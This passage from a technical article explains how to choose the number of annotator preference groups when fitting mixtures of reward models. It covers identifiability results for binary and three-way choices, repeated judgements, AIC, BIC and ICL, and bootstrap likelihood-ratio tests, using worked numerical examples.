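A developer can choose K from data only if different numbers of groups would produce different data. Statisticians call a mixture identifiable when only one set of groups and shares, ignoring order, matches the probabilities of everything the developer observes. The definition assumes unlimited annotators, so identifiability depends on the format of the data and not on noise. If two groups and three groups imply exactly the same probabilities, recruiting more annotators will never show which is right, and the developer has to ask them a different question.

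### One comparison per annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one binary comparison from each annotator is not enough. They assume that rewards are linear, r(x, y) = β·ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) is a list of numerical features of the response and β is the list of weights an annotator puts on them. Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have −β. If the first half sees a reward gap of d between two responses, the second half sees −d, and the share of all annotators who choose the first response is

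½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½,

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). This holds for every pair of responses and every β. A population split between two fiercely opposed groups therefore gives a 50-50 result on every pair, and so does a single group of people who are indifferent to everything.

The problem does not depend on an even split. If 70% of annotators have weights β and 30% have −β, the first response is preferred with probability 0.7σ(d) + 0.3σ(−d), which equals 0.4σ(d) + 0.3. If 40% have weights β and the other 60% are indifferent, the probability is 0.4σ(d) + 0.6 × 0.5, which is the same. The same probability can therefore come from a population where 30% want the opposite of what the majority wants or from one where nobody does. Replacing the indifferent annotators with any number of pairs of equal-sized groups with opposite weights would also leave the probability unchanged, so the data put no upper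 limit on K.

Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009) give a more general reason in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*. They look at how choice shares respond to small changes in features near the point where all options are equally good. The first derivative gives the mean of the weights, the second gives the means of their squares and products, and so on. With only two options, every even-order derivative is zero at that point, so binary choices yield the mean and other odd moments but not the variance. The variance can still be worked out if each weight is statistically independent of the others. Preference groups violate that assumption, because how much someone values brevity is a clue to their group and so to their other weights.

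Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove an important exception in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. Single comparisons determine almost every mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups if K = 2 is known and the annotators together compare every pair from a set of at least five items. Smaller sets have fewer pairs than unknowns. With n items, each group has n − 1 free rewards, and the groups' shares add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Four items therefore give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

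"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one. Exactly opposite groups are exceptions, as are both populations in the 70-30 example. Real groups are never exactly opposite, but identifying groups that are nearly opposite would take an enormous amount of data, and strongly opposed groups are the ones a developer most needs to find. The theorem also takes K as given, and a dataset with two responses per prompt contains no set of five items that annotators have compared in every combination.

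### Choices among three responses

Asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses solves the problem in theory. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved this for consumers choosing among products, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to annotators. One choice per person, from infinitely many people, determines the full distribution of β under these conditions:

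- Each choice is among at least three options, and an annotator picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model.
- The responses' features vary continuously over some region around zero, which can be very small.
- Annotators' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The moments of β are finite and do not grow too fast. If mₗ is the mean of the l-th power of β's length, the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite (the Carleman condition). Any finite set of groups satisfies this.

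K is then the number of distinct values of β in the population.

Offering a third option can reveal groups that pairwise comparisons miss. In this example, half of the annotators give response X a reward of 1.39, the other half give it −1.39, and everyone gives Y and Z a reward of 0. Every pairwise comparison splits 50-50 overall. When annotators choose among all three responses, the first half chooses X with probability 4/(4 + 1 + 1) = 0.667 and the second half with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 0.111. X's overall share is 38.9%, whereas indifferent annotators would choose it 33.3% of the time. No single reward function can produce both 50% in pairs and 38.9% among three. About 580 annotators making one three-way choice each would be enough to tell 38.9% from 33.3%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

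The inference depends heavily on the choice model. If Y and Z are near-duplicates and indifferent annotators treat them as one option, those annotators might choose X half the time, and a single group would look like two. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that their proof uses the assumed distribution of random errors. They also warn that the inverse problem may be ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the measured choice shares could cause large errors in the estimated distribution of β.

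Full rankings carry more information than a single pick. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, covers mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, which extend Bradley-Terry to ranked lists. If each annotator ranks n ≥ 6 items, almost all mixtures of up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups are identifiable. That allows up to two groups with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten. Some mixtures are not identifiable once the number of groups reaches (n + 1)/2.

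### A test of binary against three-way choices

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated annotators with three personalities. The items were 990 short phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The first personality, 30% of the population, likes phrases that express openness and extraversion and dislikes neurotic ones. The second, also 30%, has exactly the opposite preferences. The third, 40%, likes conscientious and agreeable phrases. Each annotator made a single choice from either two or three phrases.

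The researchers trained groups of language models with EM-DPO and with a simpler method that clusters annotators with K-means and trains a model on each cluster. For each personality, they scored the model that suited it best. The table gives the percentage of test choices that this model predicted correctly, and the average across personalities weighted by population share.

| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality | Weighted average |
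| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True personalities known, large dataset | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| EM-DPO, binary choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| K-means, three-way choices | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| K-means, binary choices | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 56.1 |
| One pooled model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 58.0 |

With binary choices, EM-DPO did no better on average than the pooled model. The proof predicts this because the two opposed personalities cancel out, so the population looks as if 40% have the third personality and 60% have no preferences. Three-way choices raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the first personality and 3.4 for its opposite, but lowered it by 1.7 for the third. They increased the reward margin, the amount by which a model favours the chosen phrase, for all three.

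Identifiability may not explain the whole gain. A pick from three phrases places one phrase above two others, so it carries more information than a binary choice even when there is only one group. The K-means method, which sorts annotators by the text they chose and doesn't use the choice model, also improved by about a point with three-way choices. The phrases' features take only the values −1, 0 and +1, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's condition on continuous features. EM-DPO with three-way choices remained 14 points below the models trained with known personalities, although those models also had much more data.

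### Repeated judgements on one pair

The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the subtitle of the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues holds only when each annotator makes a single choice. They show that binary comparisons can determine one person's β if that person judges enough different pairs. The number of pairs must be at least the number of features, so a reward with 2,880 coefficients, like the one in the persona test of *The Sign Estimator*, would require at least 2,880 pairs per person. Learning the groups takes far fewer judgements than learning each individual's reward separately, because the members of a group share one reward.

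The simplest case is a single pair, A against B, that each annotator judges m times independently. Members of group k choose A with probability pₖ, so the number of times an annotator chooses A follows a mixture of K binomial distributions. This mixture has 2K − 1 unknowns: the K probabilities and K − 1 of the groups' shares of the annotators, since the shares sum to one. The proportions of annotators who chose A zero times, once, and so on up to m times also sum to one, so they provide m independent numbers. Therefore m must be at least 2K − 1 to determine the unknowns, and a classical result on binomial mixtures shows that this is also enough when the developer considers only models with at most K groups.

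*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) extended the result from binomials to repeated observations of any kind, and proved that 2K − 2 observations can be too few. But a developer choosing K also has to rule out models with more groups than the true number. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) proved that this takes one more observation, 2K in all. So two judgements per person can confirm that a population has one group, and four can confirm that it has two.

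With only three judgements from each annotator, a population with two groups can produce the same results as one with three. In one population, two equal groups choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In another, 32% of annotators always choose A, 32% never do, and 36% choose it with probability 0.5. In both populations, 36.5% of annotators choose A all three times, 13.5% choose it twice, 13.5% once and 36.5% never, so no number of annotators would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

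The probability of any sequence of m choices is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, so the data depend only on the first m moments of p across the population. The two populations have the same mean (0.5), mean square (0.41) and mean cube (0.365). Their mean fourth powers differ (0.328 against 0.343), so a fourth judgement separates them.

| Result of four judgements | Two groups | Three groups |
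| --- | --- | --- |
| All four the same | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Three to one | 29.5% | 18.0% |
| Two to two | 4.9% | 13.5% |

A developer who looked only at the share of unanimous annotators would need about 2,100 annotators to detect the difference at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Counting the two-to-two splits would reduce this to about 100, because people who choose at random split evenly far more often than people with a strong preference.

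This example is easy because the groups are so far apart. Suppose instead that one population has two equal groups that choose A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the other has three groups at 0.36, 0.5 and 0.64, with shares of 25%, 50% and 25%. The first three moments again match exactly if the outer probabilities are left unrounded (0.5 ± 0.1414). Four judgements per person can still distinguish the populations, but only with about 3 million annotators. With 20 judgements each, about 2,000 annotators would be enough, which cuts the total from 12 million judgements to 40,000.

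Having too few judgements from each annotator also limits the K that the data can support. If each annotator judges one pair m times, some model with ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 groups fits the results perfectly, whatever the population. Suppose there are no groups, and annotators' probabilities of choosing A are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After three judgements each, equal shares of annotators will have chosen A zero, one, two and three times. Two equal groups with probabilities 0.21 and 0.79 give the same result. A developer who found that two groups fitted these data perfectly would therefore have learned nothing about whether there were two groups.

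### Different pairs that everyone judges

Asking people to judge the same pair repeatedly is artificial, and their answers would not be independent if they remembered their earlier ones. Someone who chose at random the first time and then repeated that choice would appear to have a fixed preference. Using different pairs avoids this problem and requires fewer judgements.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider K classes of people who all answer the same m binary questions. Within a class, the answers are independent, but each question can have its own probability. Allman and colleagues prove that almost all such mixtures are identifiable if

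m ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Their proof sorts the questions into three blocks and treats each block as one question with many possible answers. The numbers of possible answers, each capped at K, must add up to at least 2K + 2. For four groups, blocks of two, two and one questions have 4, 4 and 2 possible answers, and the total of 10 is just enough.

| True K | One pair repeated, at most K groups assumed | One pair repeated, no limit on groups | Different pairs, K known |
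| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 32 | 9 |

Even when the data provide more independent numbers than a model has unknowns, they may not determine those unknowns. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four binary questions. The model has 14 unknowns and the data provide 15 independent numbers, but the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of classes and shares fit the same data.

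The last column of the table is seriously limited as a guide to choosing K because the theorem assumes K is known. For example, nine shared pairs are enough to recover 16 groups if we already know there are 16. Allman and colleagues call finding the number of classes an important issue that they do not consider.

Another theorem by Vandermeulen and Scott helps when K is unknown. If no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the other groups' distributions, with negative weights allowed, three observations per person recover the groups and four rule out every other number of groups, however large K is. The theorem applies to annotators if each person's comparisons come at random from a common pool and the developer records which pair each one was. (Two would suffice if every group sometimes made a choice that no other group ever makes, but under the Bradley-Terry model every choice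 has some chance in every group.)

The condition fails for a familiar population in which one group has weights β, another has −β and a third is indifferent. On every pair, the indifferent group's choice probability is 0.5, halfway between those of the other two groups. So the weaker guarantee for three groups applies, and ruling out other values of K may take up to six comparisons per person.

### Working out who belongs to which group

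Finding out that groups exist is a different problem from finding out who belongs to them. A developer with thousands of annotators may be able to estimate the groups' rewards and shares accurately while remaining unsure of almost every individual's group.

Most pairs provide little evidence of an annotator's group, because people in different groups often agree. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree on one pair in ten. On those pairs, one group picks a given response with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and on the rest they behave identically. Each choice on a disputed pair multiplies or divides the odds of membership in a given group by 4. On average, such a choice adds (0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 = 0.83 to the log-odds of the correct group, so a randomly chosen comparison adds 0.083. The average annotator therefore takes about 36 comparisons to reach log-odds of 3.0, or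 odds of 20 to 1.

Many annotators take longer than that. After 36 comparisons, only about 40% would have odds of 20 to 1 or better in favour of their true group, and assigning everyone to their more likely group would misplace about one in eight. After five comparisons, 59% of annotators would have seen no contested pairs, so the developer could only guess their group.

### Collecting data that can show the groups

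Many preference datasets would benefit most from more judgements per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, note that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of 2.7 votes per user, spread over different prompts. A developer could keep only the most active users, but those users' preferences may differ from everyone else's.

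When the budget is fixed, collecting more judgements per person means recruiting fewer people, and the sample may then include too few members of a small group to detect it. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about four members in a sample of 200 people. Still, in the calculation with groups at 0.6 and 0.4, collecting more judgements per person is much better than recruiting more people when each person would otherwise make only a handful of comparisons.

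All annotators should judge at least some of the same pairs. If each annotator sees different prompts, the developer can compare people only through the reward model's features, and can miss a disagreement that depends on a feature the model lacks. With shared pairs, the developer can check directly whether annotators who prefer the short answer on one prompt also prefer it on another.

Contested pairs are far more informative about membership than average ones. In the example above, if every pair were contested, the average annotator would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about four comparisons instead of 36. Such pairs are hard to find because a 50-50 result from anonymous annotators could mean either disagreement or indifference. A pilot study in which the same people judge many shared pairs can distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues describe the broader problem as adaptive experimental design,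 in which a developer picks the comparison and the annotator that should add the most information about the reward model. They caution that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Pairs chosen to separate two known groups may also never expose a third, so it would be sensible to keep some randomly chosen pairs.

Three-way choices matter most when a platform cannot track its users or expects only one judgement from each. When users return, three-way choices are one option among several, because annotators could use the time it takes to read a third response to make another comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues did not compare these two uses of time. In their other experiment, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 questions with binary choices, and EM-DPO came within 2.5 percentage points of models trained with the countries known. But the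 pooled model came equally close, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well 32 binary choices reveal groups.

A developer who needs only the population's average reward can get by with less. Pooled comparisons cannot reveal this average, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a second judgement from the same annotator already allows an approximate correction to DPO. Aiyer and Shao work out how many repeats a ranking by average reward requires. They use the fact that an annotator who chooses A with probability p has a reward gap of

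log(p / (1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k.

The term pᵏ is the chance that the annotator chooses A k times in a row, so the developer can estimate its population average by counting unanimous runs, without knowing anyone's p. With m repeats, the developer can estimate the first m terms. If no reward gap is larger than 1, the error from omitting the rest is at most 0.53 with three repeats and 0.02 with ten. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the ranking has to get right. In simulations, varying the number of repeats at random brought the average down to between 1 and 2.24 per annotator and task. The method doesn't estimate K, but it assumes that people judge the same pair afresh each time.

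## Choosing K by penalizing model size

A developer still needs a rule for choosing between the fitted models, even when annotators have answered enough shared questions to distinguish two groups from three. The most common rules subtract a penalty for every parameter from each model's log-likelihood. They require little compute because they use only one good fit for each K. They work far better for reward models with a few dozen coefficients per group than for neural networks with millions.

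### Why the training likelihood cannot choose K

Increasing K never lowers the best attainable likelihood on the training data, because an extra group can always copy an existing one. The likelihood usually rises even when the extra group is spurious, because the new coefficients fit noise in the sample. In an ordinary regression, each unnecessary coefficient raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, so 50 of them raise it by about 25.

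An informal way to choose K is to plot the fit against K and look for an elbow, the point where adding groups stops improving the fit much. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) report that these plots are often inconclusive for the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable the further it is from its group's consensus ranking. They say this is typically because the distance between people's rankings and their group's consensus falls in a straight line as K grows.

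### AIC, BIC and ICL

Let L be the highest likelihood found for a given K, p the number of parameters, n the number of observations and γᵢₖ the responsibility of group k for annotator i. The developer computes one of these criteria for each K and picks the K with the lowest value:

AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

ICL = BIC − 2 Σᵢ Σₖ γᵢₖ log γᵢₖ

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is designed for prediction. A model with p fitted parameters has a log-likelihood about p units higher, on average, on its training data than on a new sample of the same size. AIC subtracts that excess and, by convention, multiplies the result by −2, so each added parameter has to raise the training log-likelihood by at least one unit to justify including it.

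The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to identify the model that generated the data. It approximates the probability of the data under each K, averaged over all plausible parameter values rather than computed only at the best-fitting ones. Its penalty per parameter is ½ log n, where n is the number of observations. This exceeds AIC's penalty once n reaches 8 and keeps growing with n. If one of the candidate models is true, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as n grows. AIC's penalty stays fixed, so it always has some chance of selecting a model with a spurious group, however large n is.

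Dziak, Coffman and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of information criteria*, note that some researchers and whole fields habitually use either AIC or BIC. The terms in the title come from medical testing, where a sensitive test misses few real cases and a specific one raises few false alarms. AIC is more sensitive than BIC but less specific.

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) favors well-separated groups. Its last term is close to zero when every annotator clearly belongs to one group, and it grows with each uncertain assignment. An annotator with responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69 log-likelihood units, while one with 0.985 and 0.015 adds 0.08.

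ICL can reject groups that really exist. Suppose two equal groups choose A over B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each of 5,000 annotators judges the pair five times. Fitting two groups instead of one raises the log-likelihood by about 37. BIC subtracts 8.5 for the two extra parameters, so it selects two groups. ICL also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about which group each annotator belongs to. With only five judgements each, most memberships are so uncertain that this penalty is roughly 3,000, and ICL selects one group. Recruiting more annotators doesn't change this, because the improvement in fit and the uncertainty penalty both grow in proportion to the number of annotators. ICL selects two groups only when each annotator makes about 35 judgements. This behavior might suit a developer who has to assign every user to a model, but it would not suit one who is estimating how opinion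 divides.

### What counts as an observation

Suppose 500 annotators make 20 comparisons each, and each additional group adds 51 parameters (50 reward coefficients and a population share). The developer has to decide whether n in the BIC formula is the number of annotators, 500, or the number of comparisons, 10,000. The table also includes two common variants. AIC3 replaces the 2 in AIC with a 3, and the adjusted BIC replaces n with (n + 2)/24.

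| Criterion | Cost of one parameter, in log-likelihood units | Gain needed for one more group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 1 | 51 |
| AIC3 | 1.5 | 76.5 |
| Adjusted BIC, counting annotators | 1.52 | 78 |
| BIC, counting annotators | 3.11 | 158 |
| BIC, counting comparisons | 4.61 | 235 |

If a third group raises the log-likelihood by 200, the developer keeps it when counting annotators and drops it when counting comparisons.

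The sample size in the penalty can reasonably be either the number of annotators or the number of comparisons. Annotators are the independent units, because the model draws a group once per annotator and one person's 20 choices are not independent of each other. But when memberships are clear, the precision of a group's reward coefficients depends on how many comparisons its members made, and only the precision of the group's estimated share of annotators depends directly on the number of annotators.

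The definition of n matters only when the gain in log-likelihood from adding a group is close to the penalty. The two penalties differ by 51/2 × log 20 = 76 units however many annotators there are, while the gain from a real group grows with every new annotator. With 700 annotators and the same gain per person, the log-likelihood rises by 280, which exceeds both penalties. If a developer's choice of K depends on the definition of n, recruiting more annotators would be more useful than debating the definition.

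Real data can produce even larger disagreements between criteria. *Teaching the apparent motion of Sun and stars across four European countries* (2024) applies latent class analysis to an astronomy test, sorting students into hidden groups by their answers. The reported AIC and BIC values imply 524 students and 53 parameters per added class, so the problem is almost the same size as the example above. The next table gives the log-likelihood gains implied by these values.

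| Number of classes | Gain from the last class added | AIC (needs 53) | AIC3 (needs 79.5) | BIC (needs 166) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 250 | keep | keep | keep |
| 3 | 101 | keep | keep | drop |
| 4 | 92 | keep | keep | drop |
| 5 | 77 | keep | drop | drop |
| 6 | 67 | keep | drop | drop |
| 7 | 57 | keep | drop | drop |
| 8 | 47 | drop | drop | drop |

BIC selects two classes, AIC3 four and AIC seven. The researchers computed only AIC and BIC, and chose seven classes. They argued that two classes merely separate high scorers from low scorers, while the seven show distinct misconceptions about the sky that match earlier studies. That is a good reason for a teacher to use seven classes, but weak evidence that seven types of student exist. The gains in fit shrink gradually from the third class on, as we would also expect if students varied continuously.

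### Testing K groups against K + 1

A significance test checks whether a gain is larger than chance would produce if the smaller model were true. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test doubles the log-likelihood gain and compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. With 51 extra parameters, a log-likelihood gain above about 34 would be significant at the 5% level.

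The chi-squared distribution is wrong for mixtures. It assumes that when the smaller model is true, exactly one setting of the larger model's parameters matches it, and that no parameter in that setting is at the edge of its allowed range. An extra group violates this assumption. If the group's share is zero, the share is at the edge of its range, and the group's 50 reward coefficients can take any values without affecting any prediction. If its rewards equal another group's, the two can split their combined share in any proportion.

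Suppose each annotator judges the same pair, A and B, twice, and everyone has the same probability of choosing A. In about half of all samples, annotators agree with themselves slightly less often than this single probability implies. The best two-group model then makes its groups identical, so its gain in fit over the one-group model is exactly zero. The gain therefore doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution, since a chi-squared variable is almost never exactly zero.

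The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test replaces the chi-squared distribution with one simulated for the problem at hand:

1. Fit models with K and K + 1 groups to the real data, and record twice the difference in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate a new dataset from the fitted K-group model. Keep the same prompts and number of comparisons, draw a group for each annotator from the estimated shares, and draw each choice from that group's Bradley-Terry probabilities.
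3. Fit both models to the simulated data and record the same difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 99.
5. Add one to the number of simulated differences that are at least as large as the real one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

If the p-value is below 0.05, the developer then tests K + 1 against K + 2, and stops at the first comparison that is not significant.

Based on the timings that Chidambaram and colleagues report for EM-DPO, fitting a model with two groups and then one with three takes about six hours on eight H100 processors, with one start each. Doing this for the real data and 99 simulated datasets would take 26 days. Extra starts matter here too, because if the larger model often stops at a poor solution on the simulated data, the simulated gains come out too small and an ordinary gain in the real data looks significant.

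The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test avoids the simulations by using an approximate formula, but its results are unreliable. The statistical packages Mplus and LatentGOLD implement it differently, and they gave p-values of 0.15 and below 0.001 for the same comparison of two classes with three. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) found p < 0.001 at every step from one class to five, so the test did not help choose among them. BIC was lowest at four classes and AIC at five, and the researchers chose four, partly based on the fifth class's size and interpretability.

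### How often the criteria find the right number

The irregularities that invalidate the chi-squared test also weaken the textbook derivations of AIC and BIC for mixtures, so the case for using them depends largely on simulations in which the experimenter knows the true K. The standard reference is *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), which reports simulations with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people for latent class models and two related kinds of mixture. One of the simulated populations had four equally large classes and eight questions. BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test identified the number of classes most consistently.

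In later tests, the distance between groups affected accuracy more than almost anything else. One set of simulations used five classes of equal size and varied the gap between neighboring classes' means from 0.2 to 1.5 standard deviations on every measurement. Each method chose among four, five and six classes. At a gap of 0.5 or less, BIC never found all five classes, and the bootstrap test found them at most 8% of the time. At 1.5, BIC always found them. The next table shows how often each method was right at a gap of 0.8 with 15 measurements per person.

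| Method | 250 people | 500 people | 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 31% | 27% | 25% |
| BIC | 1% | 60% | 100% |
| Adjusted BIC | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| Bootstrap test | 86% | 93% | 96% |

AIC did no better than guessing among the three options, which would succeed 33% of the time. It usually failed by choosing six classes. These measurements were continuous, but the results can be roughly converted to choices. Two groups that choose A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 differ by about 0.9 standard deviations on each comparison, while groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 differ by only about 0.4 standard deviations. With 15 comparisons or fewer, the groups at 0.6 and 0.4 would probably go undetected.

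*Power analysis for the bootstrap likelihood ratio test* finds that the required sample may be as small as 200 people or exceed 2,000, depending mainly on how distinct the classes are. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* reports that BIC tends to find too few classes in samples below about 300, and that AIC tends to find too many. Even with 1,000 people, fit indices including BIC picked the correct number of clusters only 42% of the time in a test by Steinley and Brusco, cited in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*

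The closest evidence on preference groups comes from marketing, where researchers fit mixtures of choice models to supermarket purchases. Each segment of shoppers has its own weights on price, promotions and brands, and shoppers choose among products by the same rule as annotators who pick the best of three responses. In one experiment, researchers simulated 864 datasets, each with two or three segments, 100 or 300 households and an average of five or ten purchases per household.

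AIC and AIC3 each selected the right number of segments in 61% of the datasets. AIC selected too many in 19%, and AIC3 in only 2%. BIC never selected too many, but it selected too few in 62% and was right in the other 38%. With six well-separated segments, 400 households and ten purchases per household, the success rates were closer, at 59% for AIC3, 54% for BIC and 52% for AIC.

The researchers preferred AIC3 because extra segments did more harm than missing ones. Overfitted models sometimes contained very small segments with extreme weights, which produced large errors for individual shoppers. A reward model for a spurious group of annotators could fail in the same way.

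Brochado and Martins (2020), in *Determining the number of components in mixture regression models*, compared 26 criteria on mixtures of regressions. AIC3 was again among the best five, along with two versions of ICL, the Hannan-Quinn criterion and AIC4, which subtracts two log-likelihood units per parameter. BIC was not among them, although the ranking changed with experimental conditions. The psychology results favor BIC and the choice results favor AIC3, and problem size probably explains much of the difference. The choice datasets were small and noisy, and BIC's heavier penalty does the most harm on such data.

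Neither set of results covers groups with 51 parameters. If the chi-squared distribution were right, AIC would add a useless group 16% of the time if the group had one parameter, 3% if it had ten, and about 0.003% if it had 51. The same calculation gives 4% to 6% for the supermarket segments, which each added six or nine parameters, but the observed rate was 19%, so the calculation understates the risk for mixtures. It still suggests that AIC's reputation for finding too many groups comes partly from models with few parameters per group. A developer can check this by simulating datasets from the fitted two-group and three-group models, with the real number of annotators and comparisons, and counting how often each criterion recovers the K used in the simulation.

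All these experiments draw people from a fixed number of types. If real preferences vary continuously, no finite K is correct, and BIC selects more groups as the sample grows. Suppose a third group improves the log-likelihood by 0.05 per annotator because it better approximates a continuous spread. With 500 annotators, the total gain is 25, less than the BIC penalty of 158. With 5,000, the gain is 250 and the penalty is 217, so BIC selects the third group even though the population hasn't changed. A significant bootstrap test is also ambiguous, because any departure from the K-group model can make the larger model fit significantly better.

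### Neural reward models

Now suppose the data are the same 10,000 comparisons, but each group has its own adapter, a set of 10 million trainable weights added to a frozen language model. A model that treats every choice as a coin flip has a log-likelihood of −10,000 × log 2 = −6,931, and a model that predicts every choice with certainty has a log-likelihood of 0. No model can therefore improve on coin flipping by more than 6,931 units. The AIC penalty for one adapter is 10 million units, and the BIC penalty is 31 million or 46 million, depending on what counts as an observation.

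No added group could justify such a penalty, whatever the annotators want, and neither could the first group. Under AIC, the developer should discard even the pooled reward model and predict every comparison with a coin flip. Reward models of this kind routinely predict preferences better than that, and AIC gives the wrong answer because of the parameter count.

AIC and BIC assume that the data determine each parameter separately, which requires many more observations than parameters. Here, an adapter has a thousand parameters for every comparison. Many combinations of its weights produce the same predictions, so moving between those combinations adds no flexibility. Training also starts from a pretrained model and usually stops before the weights have moved far, which rules out most of the functions the adapter could represent. Doubling an adapter's width doubles the penalty, even if the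 reward model's predictions hardly change.

The likelihood is no more reliable than the penalty. With a single group, a sufficiently flexible adapter trained for long enough can memorize all 10,000 choices and bring the training log-likelihood close to zero. Adding groups can then barely improve it, even if annotators disagree strongly. If the developer stops training earlier, the log-likelihood depends on the stopping point, so a comparison between K = 2 and K = 3 partly reflects how long each model was trained.

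### Linear rewards and effective parameter counts

Counting parameters becomes meaningful again if the developer freezes the language model and fits only a linear reward on its features. Liu and colleagues explain that this turns the Bradley-Terry model into a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. But the feature vectors are long, with 768 entries for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

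With 4,096 features, each group still adds 4,097 parameters. To justify another group, AIC would require the log-likelihood to rise by 4,097 out of a possible 6,931. BIC, with annotators counted as the sample size, would require an impossible 12,731. The training likelihood can also mislead, because a linear reward with 4,096 features can usually fit even random answers perfectly when there are fewer than about 8,192 comparisons. One group with all 10,000 comparisons usually couldn't do this, but two groups with 5,000 each could, so the training likelihood would approach its maximum at K = 2 even if every annotator had answered at random.

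A developer can reduce the number of parameters by keeping only the combinations of features that vary most across the responses. Keeping 50, for example, gives the 51 parameters per group used in the earlier example. The developer should choose these combinations without looking at annotators' choices, because searching for the features that best predict those choices is a form of fitting that the penalty does not cover. Two groups may still disagree about something the 50 combinations leave out. The selected K therefore reflects only the disagreements that those combinations can express, even if the developer later trains a full neural reward model for each group.

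Another option is to keep all the features, discourage large coefficients and count effective parameters. Suppose the developer subtracts ½λ times the sum of squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the restraint. For a single linear reward, the effective number of parameters is

p_eff = Σⱼ hⱼ / (hⱼ + λ),

where hⱼ measures how much information the comparisons carry about the j-th independent combination of coefficients (technically, it is an eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood). A combination that the data determine well counts as nearly one parameter, and a combination that the data barely touch counts as nearly none. If 40 of the 4,096 combinations have hⱼ = 100λ, another 100 have hⱼ = λ, and the rest have hⱼ = 0.01λ, the reward has about 129 effective parameters.

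This count can replace p in AIC, with the log-likelihood taken at the regularized fit. The result depends on λ, so the developer should set λ by the same procedure for every K. Uncertain group memberships complicate the calculation because each hⱼ then also depends on the responsibilities. The calculation is less reliable for a fully fine-tuned network, because the formula assumes that training has reached a maximum and that the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic around it. For such a network, it is simpler to measure the log-likelihood on held-out data, which AIC estimates from the training data.

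## Testing K on held-out annotators and by the stability of the groups

A developer can avoid counting parameters by testing each K on choices left out of training. The usual score is the log loss, the average of −log p over the held-out choices, where p is the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. Lower is better, and guessing 50-50 every time scores 0.693. A spurious group tends to raise the loss, whatever the reward model's size, because it fits noise that doesn't recur in new data. The K that scores best depends heavily on which choices the developer holds out.

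### Three ways to hold data out

The simplest split holds out a random fifth of all comparisons. It tests how well a model predicts the held-out judgements of people whose other judgements are in the training data, often on the same prompts.

A second way to split the data is to train on each annotator's earlier comparisons and test on their later ones. This test is harder because tastes and prompts may have changed. It suits a product with returning users.

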